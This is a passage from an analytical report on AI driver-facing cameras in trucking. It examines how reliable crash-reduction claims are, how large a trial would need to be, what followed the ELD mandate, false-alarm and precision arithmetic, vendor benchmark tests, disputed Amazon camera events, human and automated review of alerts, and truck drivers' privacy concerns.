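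In 2012, for example, the sample contained 138 fatal crashes, and they judged 44 of them preventable. The formula gives 24.1%, which they multiplied by the national total of 3,568 fatal crashes (the 2011 figure, since the 2012 one was not out yet) to get 859. The estimates for 2010 to 2012 averaged 727 fatal crashes and 801 deaths a year. The same method gave 25,007 injury crashes a year.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 75.5% fall in severe events among the 13 coached drivers at Carrier A, who had only a handful of such events to begin with. A severe event usually meant several risky behaviours at once, a near-crash or a crash. The fall was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.073). Severe events fell by 44.4% at Carrier B, and using that figure instead would cut the estimate from 801 deaths to about 470.

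The margin of error is also far too narrow. For 2012, Soccolich and Hickman give a range of 22.7% to 25.5% for the share of fatal crashes prevented. A range that narrow would be expected if they had examined all 3,568 fatal crashes in the country. A simple calculation based on 138 crashes gives roughly 18% to 30%, and the range would be wider still if it allowed for uncertainty in the 75.5%.

In the AAA Foundation's analysis, Camden and colleagues used the same criteria for preventable crashes as the earlier estimate, but took fatal crashes from a national database of such crashes instead of a small sample. They counted 561 deaths a year in preventable crashes. Even if cameras had prevented all of those crashes, they would have saved fewer lives than the earlier estimate of 801. That estimate included buses and covered fewer years, but buses explain little of the gap. For 2011, the two studies'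 totals for all fatal crashes differ by only about 200.

Soccolich and Hickman call their result a best case because it assumes that every carrier follows the coaching programme. Del Lisk, a vice president at Lytx, likewise told Lockridge that a camera without coaching would not "do a lot to move the needle", and the company opposed making cameras compulsory because a law could not guarantee the coaching. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, thought the study could be a model for other research. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called its methodology faulty, and had the better case on the arithmetic.

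### Crash figures from vendors and insurers

Three of the eight vendor case studies give a percentage fall in crashes alone. Cox Petroleum Transport put DriveCam in 100 tankers and reported 80% fewer at-fault crashes in the first year. Reynolds Catering, which has 180 trucks, reported 61% fewer crashes with SmartDrive, a rival system, and West Horsely Dairy reported 66% fewer with the same system. AmeriGas reported a 55% reduction with DriveCam, but that figure combines crashes with other safety events. The other four customers reported only on risky behaviour or gave no percentage.

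Vendors choose which customers to feature, and a carrier whose crashes went up is unlikely to appear on their websites. The percentages can also be based on very few crashes. In a fleet of 100 tankers, an 80% reduction could mean one crash instead of five. No one seems to have checked the details closely, either. According to one case study, 225 trucks drove 14 million miles a month, which would require each truck to average 86 mph day and night. The 14 million miles is probably the total for a year.

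Even an accurate before-and-after figure can mislead because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad year to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 100 carriers are equally safe and each averages ten crashes a year. By luck alone, about eight of them will have 15 or more crashes in a given year, and those eight are the most likely to buy cameras. The next year they will average ten crashes again, so a carrier that had 15 can expect a fall of a third even if the cameras do nothing.

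Carriers that buy cameras may also already differ from those that don't. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) cites research showing that larger carriers comply better with safety rules. A carrier that takes safety seriously may also hire a new safety manager or buy trucks with automatic emergency braking in the same year as it installs cameras. A simple before-and-after comparison includes the effects of those changes in its estimate of the cameras' effect.

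Crash numbers also rise and fall across the whole industry. Between 2004 and 2009, fatal truck crashes in the US fell by 33% and injury crashes by 37%, which Camden and colleagues attribute mainly to the recession. Recent declines have been smaller. ATRI (2026) reports that heavy-truck crash rates fell by 2.6% between 2021 and 2024. *High deductibles vs. low coverage* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the injury crash rate had fallen 15.3% from its peak by 2024.

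The most prominent figures for AI cameras have the same problems on a much larger scale. Samsara (2025), a vendor, announced that crash rates fell by nearly 75% over 30 months at customers using its full package of dual-facing cameras, automatic in-cab alerts and AI coaching. Among customers with at least 175 vehicles, the reduction was 37% overall, 73% with the full package and 19% with only a road-facing camera.

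The cameras may not explain all of these differences. Customers chose what to buy, and those that paid for coaching may have managed safety better in other ways. Samsara compares each group with its own first month on the system, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without cameras. Customers who saw little improvement may also have cancelled before the 30 months ended. The customers include builders and local governments as well as freight carriers.

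On the other hand, using the first month as the baseline avoids some regression to the mean, because the carriers had already decided to buy by then. The 73% fall is also far larger than the recent industry trend. Some of it may well be real, but the data don't show how much.

Insurers have reported smaller effects, with 10% to 45% fewer claims when carriers combined driver-facing cameras with coaching, according to ENR's *Can Driver-Facing Cameras Make Heavy Construction Trucks Safer?*, which cites ATRI's research. But claims can fall even if crashes don't, because a carrier may avoid a claim when footage shows that the other driver was at fault.

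### How large a trial would have to be

A trial with a control group would solve most of these problems, but crashes are so rare that it would need thousands of trucks. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect. For two equal groups of trucks, the approximate distance each group must drive is:

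Million miles per group = 7.85 × (rate without cameras + rate with cameras) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

The rates are crashes per million miles, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and false-positive risk. In 2015, US police reported about 1.48 large-truck crashes per million miles, by Camden and colleagues' figures. If cameras reduced that by 20%, to 1.184, the calculation would be:

7.85 × (1.48 + 1.184) ÷ 0.296² = about 240 million miles

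At 100,000 miles per truck, that is 2,400 trucks in each group for a year. But a 20% fall in all crashes is a lot to expect, because cameras can mainly affect crashes that the driver could have prevented, and those would have to fall by more than half. Counting only preventable crashes, which averaged about 0.44 per million miles in 2010 to 2015, makes more sense. The trial then has to be larger because there are fewer of them.

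| Crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Miles per group to detect a 20% fall | Trucks per group for one year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All reported to police | 1.48 | 240 million | 2,400 |
| Preventable by the truck driver | 0.44 | 800 million | 8,000 |
| Injury and fatal | 0.31 | 1.1 billion | 11,000 |
| Fatal only | 0.013 | 27 billion | 270,000 |

These are minimum sizes. The formula assumes that crashes are independent of one another, so a trial that assigned whole depots or carriers to each group would need more trucks. Detecting a smaller effect would also take more trucks. Each group would need about 25,000 to detect an 11.6% fall in preventable crashes, the break-even point in the AAA Foundation's analysis. Cameras could therefore prevent enough crashes to be worth their cost, and a trial with several thousand trucks would probably still miss the effect.

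The coaching trials were much smaller than this. The data Soccolich presented in 2022 covered 3.8 million miles, in which one would expect about two preventable crashes.

Large carriers could run a proper trial, however. A company the size of Swift could fit cameras in a randomly chosen half of its trucks first and the other half a year or two later. Vendors already have data on enough miles. Samsara's review of 2025 covers 90 billion, but its crash figures lack a fair comparison group.

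### What happened when logging devices became compulsory

A government rule can allow a larger comparison than most trials could. US regulators began requiring ELDs in nearly all long-haul trucks on 18 December 2017 and increased the penalties for driving without one on 1 April 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule mainly affected small carriers and owner-operators.

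In a study published in 2021, supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller used this difference as a natural experiment, in which researchers don't decide who is affected. According to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they analysed four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Eight large carriers that already had ELDs served as the control group.

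The mandate clearly improved compliance with the limits on driving hours. Before it, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of their inspections of independent owner-operators. The share dropped to 8.0% in the first few months and to 6.0% under strict enforcement, as the three researchers explain in MH&L's *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

Crashes did not fall when violations did. Independent owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes per week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017. Large carriers had slightly fewer, but that drop could be chance. More freight or more small carriers could explain some of the increase. The researchers allowed for both and still found no improvement among small carriers relative to large ones, and some evidence that small carriers had got worse.

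Meanwhile, weekly violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 43% among independent owner-operators, from 248 to 356, compared with 6.5% at large carriers. According to Walton College, the rise in the journal paper was smaller, at 26% for single-truck carriers.

Time pressure is a likely reason. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver. A driver who had lost three hours at a loading dock could drive late and hide it in a paper log. An ELD forces the driver to stop on time, so the only way to protect the day's pay is to cover the miles faster. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that drivers were "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window". Scott gave a similar explanation in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*.

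The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Inspection and crash records don't show what deadline a driver was trying to meet, and a change in what police officers looked for could account for some of the extra violations. The researchers published their data and encouraged others to repeat the analysis. Elking (2022), a separate study with a similar design, also found that the mandate had not reduced road deaths.

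Crashes did not fall, but regulators had never expected a large drop. In 2015, the Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Large trucks had about 415,000 crashes that year, so the predicted reduction was less than 0.5%, probably too small to show up in nine months of data. The rise in unsafe driving is therefore stronger evidence about the mandate's effect than the lack of a fall in crashes.

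The effects of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate do not show that cameras would make driving more dangerous. ELDs do nothing to discourage speeding, but modern camera systems can flag it, which would make it harder for drivers to make up time unnoticed. The mandate also had the most effect on drivers who work for themselves or for very small companies and often have no supervisor to coach them.

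Drivers can comply much better with a monitored rule while crashes stay the same or even rise. If a carrier installs cameras but keeps the same pay and delivery times, drivers are under the same pressure to hurry. They might skimp on work the camera misses, such as checking the brakes and tyres before setting off.

### Recent and continuing research

Independent research on AI cameras has so far focused on how well they detect unsafe behaviour. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), from the Virginia Tech institute, compares detection by products from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, and what heavy-vehicle drivers think of them, but does not measure crashes. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on software that models the driver, vehicle and road together, includes an on-road study of warnings but states that its tests do not establish crash reduction.

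ATRI is comparing carriers' safety figures for the year before and the year after they deployed driver-facing cameras, and this study is the most likely to add crash evidence soon. Carriers had until 24 July 2026 to respond, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* (2026). ATRI also plans to identify which ways of managing the data are associated with better safety results. It had published no findings by early December.

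With enough large carriers, the study could easily cover the hundreds of millions of miles that the earlier trials lacked, but its design has two weaknesses. Carriers volunteer, and those that are pleased with their cameras have more reason to take part. The study also uses only one year of pre-deployment figures, which is a poor baseline if a carrier bought cameras because that year was bad. ATRI could reduce the second problem by asking for three or four earlier years. If the carriers installed their cameras at different times, it could also compare those that already had them with those that did not yet, which would help separate the cameras' effect from the industry-wide trend.

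## How often are the alarms wrong, and what follows?

Most alarms for a rare event, such as a driver falling asleep, can be false even if the camera misjudges only one harmless minute in a thousand. Independent false-alarm rates for today's AI truck cameras in ordinary use are hard to find. Public tests mostly measure how often the cameras catch risky behaviour, but many drivers complain that the cameras record events when they have done nothing wrong.

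### Why most alerts can be wrong

If a driver is on the phone and the camera doesn't react, that is a missed event. If the camera reports a phone when the driver is only scratching an ear, that is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of real events that the camera catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless moments that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

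Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alarms)

Drivers and supervisors mostly notice precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because they see the alerts but not the thousands of moments when the camera correctly gave none. Precision depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. As an illustration not based on any particular product, suppose software checks a driver for drowsiness once a minute during a ten-hour shift, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check. The driver has one real drowsy event per 100 hours, and the software detects 90% of them.

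False alarms per shift: 600 checks × 0.1% = 0.6

True alerts per shift: 0.1 events × 90% = 0.09

Precision: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.6) = 13%

About seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | True alerts per shift | False alarms per shift | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.09 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Software detects every event | 0.10 | 0.6 | 14% |
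| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Driver has one event every 10 hours | 0.90 | 0.6 | 60% |

Precision improves greatly with a tenfold cut in false alarms but hardly at all with better detection. The last row also means that the most careful drivers get the least reliable alerts, since a driver who never nods off can receive only false alarms. If coaching halved the number of real events, precision would fall from 13% to 7% with the same camera.

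A published false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes an alarm from outside trucking that predicts when a driver will take over from automation. At one setting, its false alarm rate was 5.3% of short intervals but 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them. Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving, which is what a driver would notice. That setting predicted 57% of takeovers, while a stricter one produced false alarms in 2.3% of windows but predicted 33% of takeovers.

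### A drowsiness alarm that counted mirror checks

A drowsiness alarm tested in a large US road trial had serious trouble with false alerts. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009), sponsored by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, analysed data from 102 drivers at three carriers, who drove 46 trucks for 2.4 million miles. The device was a prototype that used a near-infrared camera on the dashboard to estimate PERCLOS. It warned drivers in the test group when they seemed drowsy, while a control group drove without warnings. Data collection began in 2002, so the device was far older than today's AI cameras.

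The software counted some ordinary actions, such as checking the mirrors, as eye closure. If it counted six seconds of mirror checks in a minute, PERCLOS for that minute would be ten percentage points too high. The researchers tried to exclude periods when the device was probably unreliable, but many false alerts remained. The camera's position on the dashboard may have contributed. The device also could not reliably find the eyes of the one driver who wore glasses while testing it, and the researchers left him out of the analysis.

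Drivers who received the warnings had lower PERCLOS overall, which suggests they were less drowsy. But they did not differ significantly from the other drivers in safety-critical events, and they did not sleep more or better. The report's abstract calls the device's overall effect on safety positive, which is generous because the report's summary calls the results on performance in conflict situations inconclusive. The trial is a poor guide to what an accurate alarm would do. The much larger reductions at the Australian freight company came from a later device, with people confirming each event.

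Drivers who disliked the system tended to have a lower share of valid alerts, and those who liked it tended to benefit more. The dislike could reflect annoyance at invalid alerts, or it could reflect a lack of need, since a driver who is seldom drowsy would also get few valid alerts and have little to gain from the device. The comparison involved very few drivers and cannot separate the two explanations.

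False alarms seem to have hurt drivers' opinion of the device more than their willingness to heed it. In surveys of 48 participants, drivers were optimistic about its safety benefits beforehand and roughly neutral afterwards. Many found it hard to overlook false alerts, even though the researchers had explained that the device worked poorly in daylight and at dawn and dusk. Yet drivers said they seldom ignored it, and most continued to rely on it. The researchers had hoped that drivers would stop to rest when it warned them of drowsiness, but they often phoned someone or rolled down a window instead.

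### What track tests of AI cameras leave out

The best-known comparison of AI truck cameras is *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, which the Virginia Tech institute completed in 2023 and last revised in October 2025. Motive, one of the three vendors compared, paid for the study and chose which behaviours to test. The researchers mounted the cameras side by side in one truck on a closed track. One driver performed six risky behaviours 39 times each, in daylight, at twilight and at night, and the researchers recorded whether each camera gave the right alert in the cab.

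In late 2024 the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested the same six behaviours in a heavy truck with a camera from another vendor, Nauto. The test, reported in *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), again used one driver and behaviours that the sponsor had selected. The table gives the share of trials in which the driver received the correct alert.

| Behaviour | Motive, 2023 | Samsara, 2023 | Lytx, 2023 | Nauto, 2024 |
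|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% | 100% |
| Texting with the phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% | 100% |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53% | 15% | 8% | 100% |
| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | switched off | 95% |
| No seat belt | 100% | not properly enabled | 100% | 100% |

In the 2023 test, the Lytx camera gave an alert in 73% of phone calls by day but in none at twilight or night. The Nauto results suggest that cameras have become better at detecting phones, though the two tests were more than a year apart and did not compare the cameras directly. Nauto's camera had more trouble with hazards outside the cab. In a separate test in a lighter vehicle, it gave no night-time collision warning for a pedestrian when the driver was watching the road.

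Settings explain some of the 2023 gaps. The Samsara camera was set to alert only after a driver had followed one second behind the vehicle ahead for 15 seconds, and the test driver stayed about one second behind for 30 seconds. Because the driver was so close to the limit, small errors in measuring the distance could determine whether an alert sounded. Customers can often change such settings, and the researchers note that vendors allow this because drivers complained about frequent alerts.

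The overall scores that circulated afterwards were also unfair to Lytx and Samsara. Bulk Transporter's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study* reported success rates of 86% for Motive, 32% for Lytx and 21% for Samsara. You can reproduce those averages by counting dashboard alerts as well as cab alerts and scoring Lytx's switched-off stop-sign alert and Samsara's seat-belt alert as zero. Without those two zeros, Lytx scores 38% and Samsara 26%, still well below Motive.

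The larger problem is that neither test measured precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A camera that sounded an alert every few seconds would score 100% in a table like this. Jim Brady, a vice president at Lytx, objected at the time that a device could catch more events "at the expense of being significantly noisier". The researchers watched for false alerts and saw none, but they told Bulk Transporter that they had not designed the study to measure them.

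The lack of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that they are rare. At the illustrative rate of 0.6 false alarms per ten-hour shift, one would occur about every 17 hours. The test consisted of 234 short trials, and if each lasted a minute, they would total less than four hours. The driver also misbehaved on purpose in those trials, whereas false alarms come from ordinary driving. There was some evidence of a problem in the field, where Lytx had switched off its stop-sign alert for all customers because it produced so many false alarms.

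Brady said that Lytx's customers get precision of 95% or better on real roads. That is the vendor's own figure, and an average across many types of alert can be high even when precision is low for a rare type. If drivers follow too closely ten times a shift and the camera detects nine of those instances, it can raise one false alarm in about 1,300 checks and still have 95% precision. For drowsiness in the earlier example, it could raise only one in about 127,000. Even if the 95% figure is right for every type of alert, precision doesn't measure missed events, so a camera could reach 95% while missing most phone calls.

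Cameras have more trouble monitoring drivers in ordinary driving than on a test track. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) attributes this to changing light, faces and hands that are often hidden from the camera, and harmless actions that look risky. A prototype in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection* detected every distraction that 27 volunteers acted out, but recognised normal, forward-facing posture in only 20 of them, a weakness that a test reporting only distractions would have missed.

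The recent independent study that comes closest to a field measurement is a survey of private car owners. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a driver-facing camera for *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, and designed the questions with Subaru. Of the owners who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days, 81% said they had been alerted when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had been about to fall asleep.

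The 81% is a share of drivers, not of alerts, so the share of alerts that were wrong could be higher or lower. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men over 60. Owners also judged some correct alerts to be false. When asked what they had been doing during distraction alerts they considered false, 37% mentioned looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which does take a driver's eyes off the road. Still, 70% of all respondents wanted the system in their next car. They may tolerate its mistakes partly because the alerts don't go to an employer.

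### When a wrong event affects pay

The most detailed accounts of disputed events come from parcel delivery, where drivers use vans, make short trips and stop constantly, unlike long-haul truckers. In 2021 Amazon began fitting Netradyne cameras in vans run by the small companies that deliver its parcels, and required drivers to sign a consent form covering their biometric data. In Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021), six drivers and the owner of one delivery company described recurring mistakes by the cameras.

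Some false alarms were recognition errors. A driver in Oklahoma said that the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs, and a few times detected a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. A driver in Alabama said that looking in the mirror before changing lanes counted as distraction. The prototype from the 2000s had much the same fault.

Other complaints were about blame. Several drivers got an event for following too closely when another car had cut in front of them. Amazon's limit was a gap of 0.6 seconds or less, so the camera could have measured the gap correctly and still recorded a fault that was not the driver's. Drivers also got events for stopping beyond a stop sign where a bush or tree blocked the view. More accurate image recognition would fix the imaginary stop sign, but not these cases unless the vendor also changed the rule for what counts as an event.

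The events counted towards a weekly rating for each driver, from "fantastic" to "poor", and towards a scorecard for the delivery company. Safety and compliance made up 40% of the company's score, according to an internal document that Vice obtained. A company needed fewer than five events per 100 routes to earn "fantastic" for distraction. One owner said the top rating was worth 15 cents a parcel, or $3,000 a week for a company that delivered 20,000 parcels.

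With 0.6 false alarms per shift, as in the illustrative example, a company would collect about 60 false events per 100 routes even if no driver looked at a phone. To stay under the limit of five per 100 routes, the camera would need fewer than one false alarm in 12,000 checks. Some delivery companies earned the top rating, so the real rate of false distraction events was probably much lower than in the example, unless drivers were avoiding the camera.

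A driver in Kentucky said that most of his colleagues covered their cameras with stickers. Other drivers stopped twice at stop signs, once at the sign, for the camera, and again where they could see the crossing traffic. In a message posted on Reddit, one company owner told drivers that a single Netradyne event of any kind would cost them their bonus. Even if false events occurred only once in 20 shifts, a driver working four shifts a week would have nearly a one-in-five chance of losing that week's bonus because of one.

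Delivery companies could dispute an event through an automated portal. Amazon told Vice that its employees manually reviewed every appealed event so that mistakes would not affect drivers or companies. But four drivers and the company owner said an appeal was not really possible in most circumstances. A driver in Los Angeles said his company had emailed Amazon for the images behind his events and received no answer. The driver in Oklahoma said managers would not pursue an appeal unless he already had clear evidence, which is hard to get without the video. The owner considered appeals futile because there were so many events, each took time to review, and Amazon seldom overturned one.

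Both accounts could be true. Amazon could have reviewed every appeal it received while most disputed events never became appeals.

Amazon also defended the cameras on their results. Its spokesperson Alexandra Miller said that since the company installed them, accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77%, and distracted driving by 75%. The last two figures depend on the same cameras whose accuracy the drivers disputed, and putting a sticker over the lens also reduces recorded events. The accident figure does not have that weakness, but it has no comparison group. Six drivers out of about 115,000 are too few to establish how common the errors were, and the software may have improved since 2021. But their accounts show that one unreliable alert could cost money in several ways, and that drivers had little chance of correcting it.

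### Human review and its limits

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a person watch the clip before it counts against the driver. The reviewer may work for the vendor, as at Swift, or for the carrier, and can dismiss an alarm set off by a yield sign or a mirror check before a manager sees it.

Reviewing alerts takes a lot of time when precision is low. In the illustrative example, a carrier with 1,000 drivers on the road would get about 690 drowsiness alerts a day. Checking them at a minute each would take eleven and a half hours, about ten of them spent on false alarms. The Amazon contractor who spoke to Vice complained of this "massive workload". Reviewers also make mistakes. If they rejected 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real events, precision would rise from 13% to 74%, but about one in four confirmed events would still be a false alarm.

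Reviewers cannot correct some errors. Missed events never reach the review queue, and a short clip may not show why a driver acted as they did. A reviewer who must apply a fixed definition may confirm a 0.6-second following gap even though another car caused it. Review also means that more strangers watch the driver, and it delays alerts to the dispatcher about drowsy drivers.

Later review also does not stop alerts from sounding in the cab. The contractor said the cameras beeped at drivers all day and distracted them. A Lytx spokesperson warned of "alert fatigue", in which drivers who hear too many false alerts start ignoring all of them. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, a summary of research published in 2026, also warns that too many alerts can reduce drivers' attention and the benefits of the technology.

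Vendors are now trying to replace much of this review with software. In April 2026, LightMetrics announced a program that rechecks every alert in the cloud before it reaches a manager, using more computing power than a device in a truck has (Work Truck's *LightMetrics Introduces ΦFP AI Layer Filter for Safety Alerts* (2026)). This could make careful checking affordable for small carriers. But a second program that examines the same images may repeat the first one's mistakes, so a carrier would want to know the precision of the alerts that pass the filter, measured on a sample of clips people have checked.

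Another vendor, Isaac, took a different approach in October 2026, offering adjustable warnings and tools for drivers to coach themselves. *Isaac aims to cut managers' workloads with AI* (Roberto, 2026) reports that the aim is to give managers fewer videos to watch. Drivers who see their own clips first can also catch errors that a stranger would miss, provided they have a way to report them.

Netradyne's AI agents go further by acting on events as well as sorting them. Lockridge (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*, reports that the company's software already selected the intervention it rated most effective, and that the new version also starts and carries out the follow-up. Other agents give drivers recognition for good driving and write reports for the carrier's leadership.

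Automation has advantages here. Soccolich's data favoured prompt coaching, and software can respond the same day. It can also apply the same rule to every driver, while a busy manager may coach some and forget others. But a manager who opens a clip to discuss it also ends up checking whether the event was real. If an agent sends the message, assigns the training and updates the score, that check may not happen, and a fault in the classifier would go uncorrected for every driver it affects.

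How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An unnecessary five-minute lesson takes five minutes of a driver's time, and a carrier could reasonably automate that. Before withholding a bonus or putting a warning on file, the carrier could require a person to watch the clip. Otherwise, nobody may look at the video until the driver appeals, and a driver can hardly appeal without seeing the clip and knowing which rule the software applied.

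## What do drivers think of the cameras, and what changes their minds?

In the largest survey on the subject, truck drivers who work with a driver-facing camera rated it 2.24 out of 10 on average. They rated road-facing cameras 8.19, so most of them do not object to video itself. Drivers think somewhat better of driver-facing cameras at carriers that record only around events and use the clips for training, but the scores there are still low. Most other advice on persuading drivers to accept the cameras is untested.

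### ATRI's survey

ATRI surveyed more than 2,000 drivers in the summer of 2022 and published the results in April 2023 as *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*. The 2.24 figure comes from the 650 drivers who had a driver-facing camera at the time, according to Overdrive's *New research confirms truckers' disdain for driver-facing cameras* (2023).

ATRI is the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* notes. But FreightWaves reported that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) helped make the survey a priority and influenced its questions. A bigger weakness is that drivers chose whether to take part. OOIDA's magazine, Land Line, shared the invitation in *Research group seeks input from truckers on driver-facing cameras*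 (2022), and drivers who feel strongly about cameras had more reason to respond.

ATRI also asked for separate scores on safety, litigation and privacy. Privacy scored lowest, at 1.73 among current users. Drivers with cameras rated the cameras' effect on litigation at about 4, according to Wendt.

Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did. Some women said that employees who reviewed footage had spied on them for pleasure, commented on their looks or sexually harassed them, according to Bulk Transporter's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval*.

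Trade reports disagree on some of these numbers. Wendt gives 2.6 for overall approval and 24% for the gap between women and men. The figures of 2.24 and 34% come from Alex Leslie, an ATRI researcher, in CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras*. Both sets lead to much the same conclusions.

Leslie also pointed out that a low average can hide a wide range of opinion. Three drivers who score the camera 0 and one who scores it 10 would average 2.5, which is close to the actual result.

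Current users rated the cameras more than twice as high as drivers who had never had one did. ATRI takes this as a sign that experience improves opinion, and Leslie notes that road-facing cameras were also unpopular when they were new. But ATRI did not compare the same drivers' opinions before and after installation. Drivers who strongly dislike the cameras may avoid carriers that use them, which would make current users a more tolerant group even if nobody had changed their mind.

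Road-facing cameras are also an imperfect precedent. They mostly film other people's driving, so a driver can benefit from one without giving up much privacy.

### A home with a camera in it

Long-haul drivers live in their trucks for days or weeks at a time. "Our personal space is just like a home," one driver told ATRI, adding that owning the truck did not give a company the right to watch him. Some drivers said cameras had switched on at random, or a safety manager had brought up footage from when they were off duty. ATRI considered such cases rare but thought they added a lot to drivers' privacy concerns.

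Andrew King, an analyst at OOIDA's research foundation, compared the camera to one that watches an office worker's desk. "No one wants to be watched all day," he told Land Line. The comparison is imperfect because looking at a phone for five seconds is much more dangerous while driving a truck than at a desk. It works better when the truck is parked, because the safety case for filming is weak then.

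*Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems* (Camden, Glenn and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers' objections in more detail. Researchers at the Virginia Tech institute held four online focus groups with 24 people, of whom 13 drove commercial vehicles such as heavy trucks and 11 drove lighter vehicles for work. The funders included General Motors and the federal trucking regulator. A researcher opened each session by explaining how driver-facing cameras can improve safety, then asked about privacy, micromanagement and safety, so we can't tell which of these subjects the drivers would have raised unprompted.

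Audio recording bothered several drivers as much as video did, because a driver may discuss money with a spouse or an illness with a doctor over the phone. One said his company had promised to record only video, but that a colleague lost his job after criticising a manager aloud in the cab. He suspected the camera had recorded the remark, though he had no proof.

Some drivers also doubted what their company told them about recording. The researchers call it a misconception that cameras record all the time. But one participant said his company had told drivers that the camera recorded only after a trigger. He said he found out in his boss's office that it was recording on a 30-day loop. Another said that safety staff had shown clips of drivers' mistakes to everyone. Explaining the technology better would not reassure these drivers, because they believe they have seen their employer break its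 word.

### Footage that can be used against the driver

Drivers also worry about how a clip could be used after a crash. One gave ATRI the example of a car that runs a red light and hits a truck. The road-facing camera proves that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the driver taking a drink at that moment. *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (Transport Topics, 2023) quotes him as saying that the second camera would only "provide ammo to lawyers or your own company".

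In the focus groups, seven of the 13 commercial drivers complained that managers used the cameras to find fault with harmless things, such as eating a granola bar at the wheel. This was the most common complaint. Five thought the cameras existed to punish drivers, not to make them safer, and some believed colleagues had lost their jobs over footage. False alarms added to the distrust.

These drivers also doubted that the cameras improve safety. Of the seven commercial drivers who had worked with a driver-facing camera, at most one thought it made driving safer. By contrast, four of the six light-vehicle drivers with a camera said it had improved their habits, such as wearing a seat belt and staying off the phone. The groups are tiny, but their answers are a reason to doubt that experience alone persuades truck drivers.

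### Skill, pay and somewhere to park

Many drivers also take the camera as an insult to their skill. *Data Driven* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy's book on surveillance in trucking, draws on about ten years of research, much of it conversations with truckers. When she asked what had drawn them to the job, they consistently said that they did not want someone looking over their shoulder. With the camera, a driver with millions of safe miles learns that the company no longer trusts him to do the work. In a Phenomenal World interview, *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy said many truckers told her that monitors in the cab made them feel like "criminals or children".

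This complaint also has a practical side. Drivers in the focus groups described exceeding the speed limit to keep a safe space around the vehicle, and said that a camera would record only the speeding. Experienced drivers sometimes do have a good reason to break a rule, though drivers can also be mistaken or making excuses, and a manager who sees only a score cannot tell which is the case.

One driver told ATRI that the cameras "actually endanger my safety" because being watched made him nervous. The coaching trials don't suggest that this is common, since recorded events fell in most of them, but they can't rule it out for particular drivers. The effect may be worse with continuous recording, which drivers in ATRI's survey said made them anxious in difficult situations.

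Levy argues more broadly that fatigue monitoring treats a symptom of truckers' pay and working conditions. Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile and often pay nothing for time spent waiting at loading docks or stuck in traffic. US law also exempts truckers from the overtime rules that cover most workers. By Levy's figures, a driver's average annual pay fell from $110,000 in 1980 to $47,000 in 2022, after deregulation led carriers to compete by cutting freight rates. These conditions give drivers a strong reason to keep going when tired. Levy calls monitoring "digital duct tape" that holds a bad arrangement together, and she would change the pay system and extend overtime protection to truckers.

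OOIDA also puts working conditions first. Lewie Pugh began his list of critical issues with truck parking when he testified for the association before a House committee in March 2025. In Senate testimony that July, OOIDA asked for more parking, better driver training and access to restrooms where drivers load and unload. A camera's drowsiness alarm is much less useful if the driver has nowhere to park.

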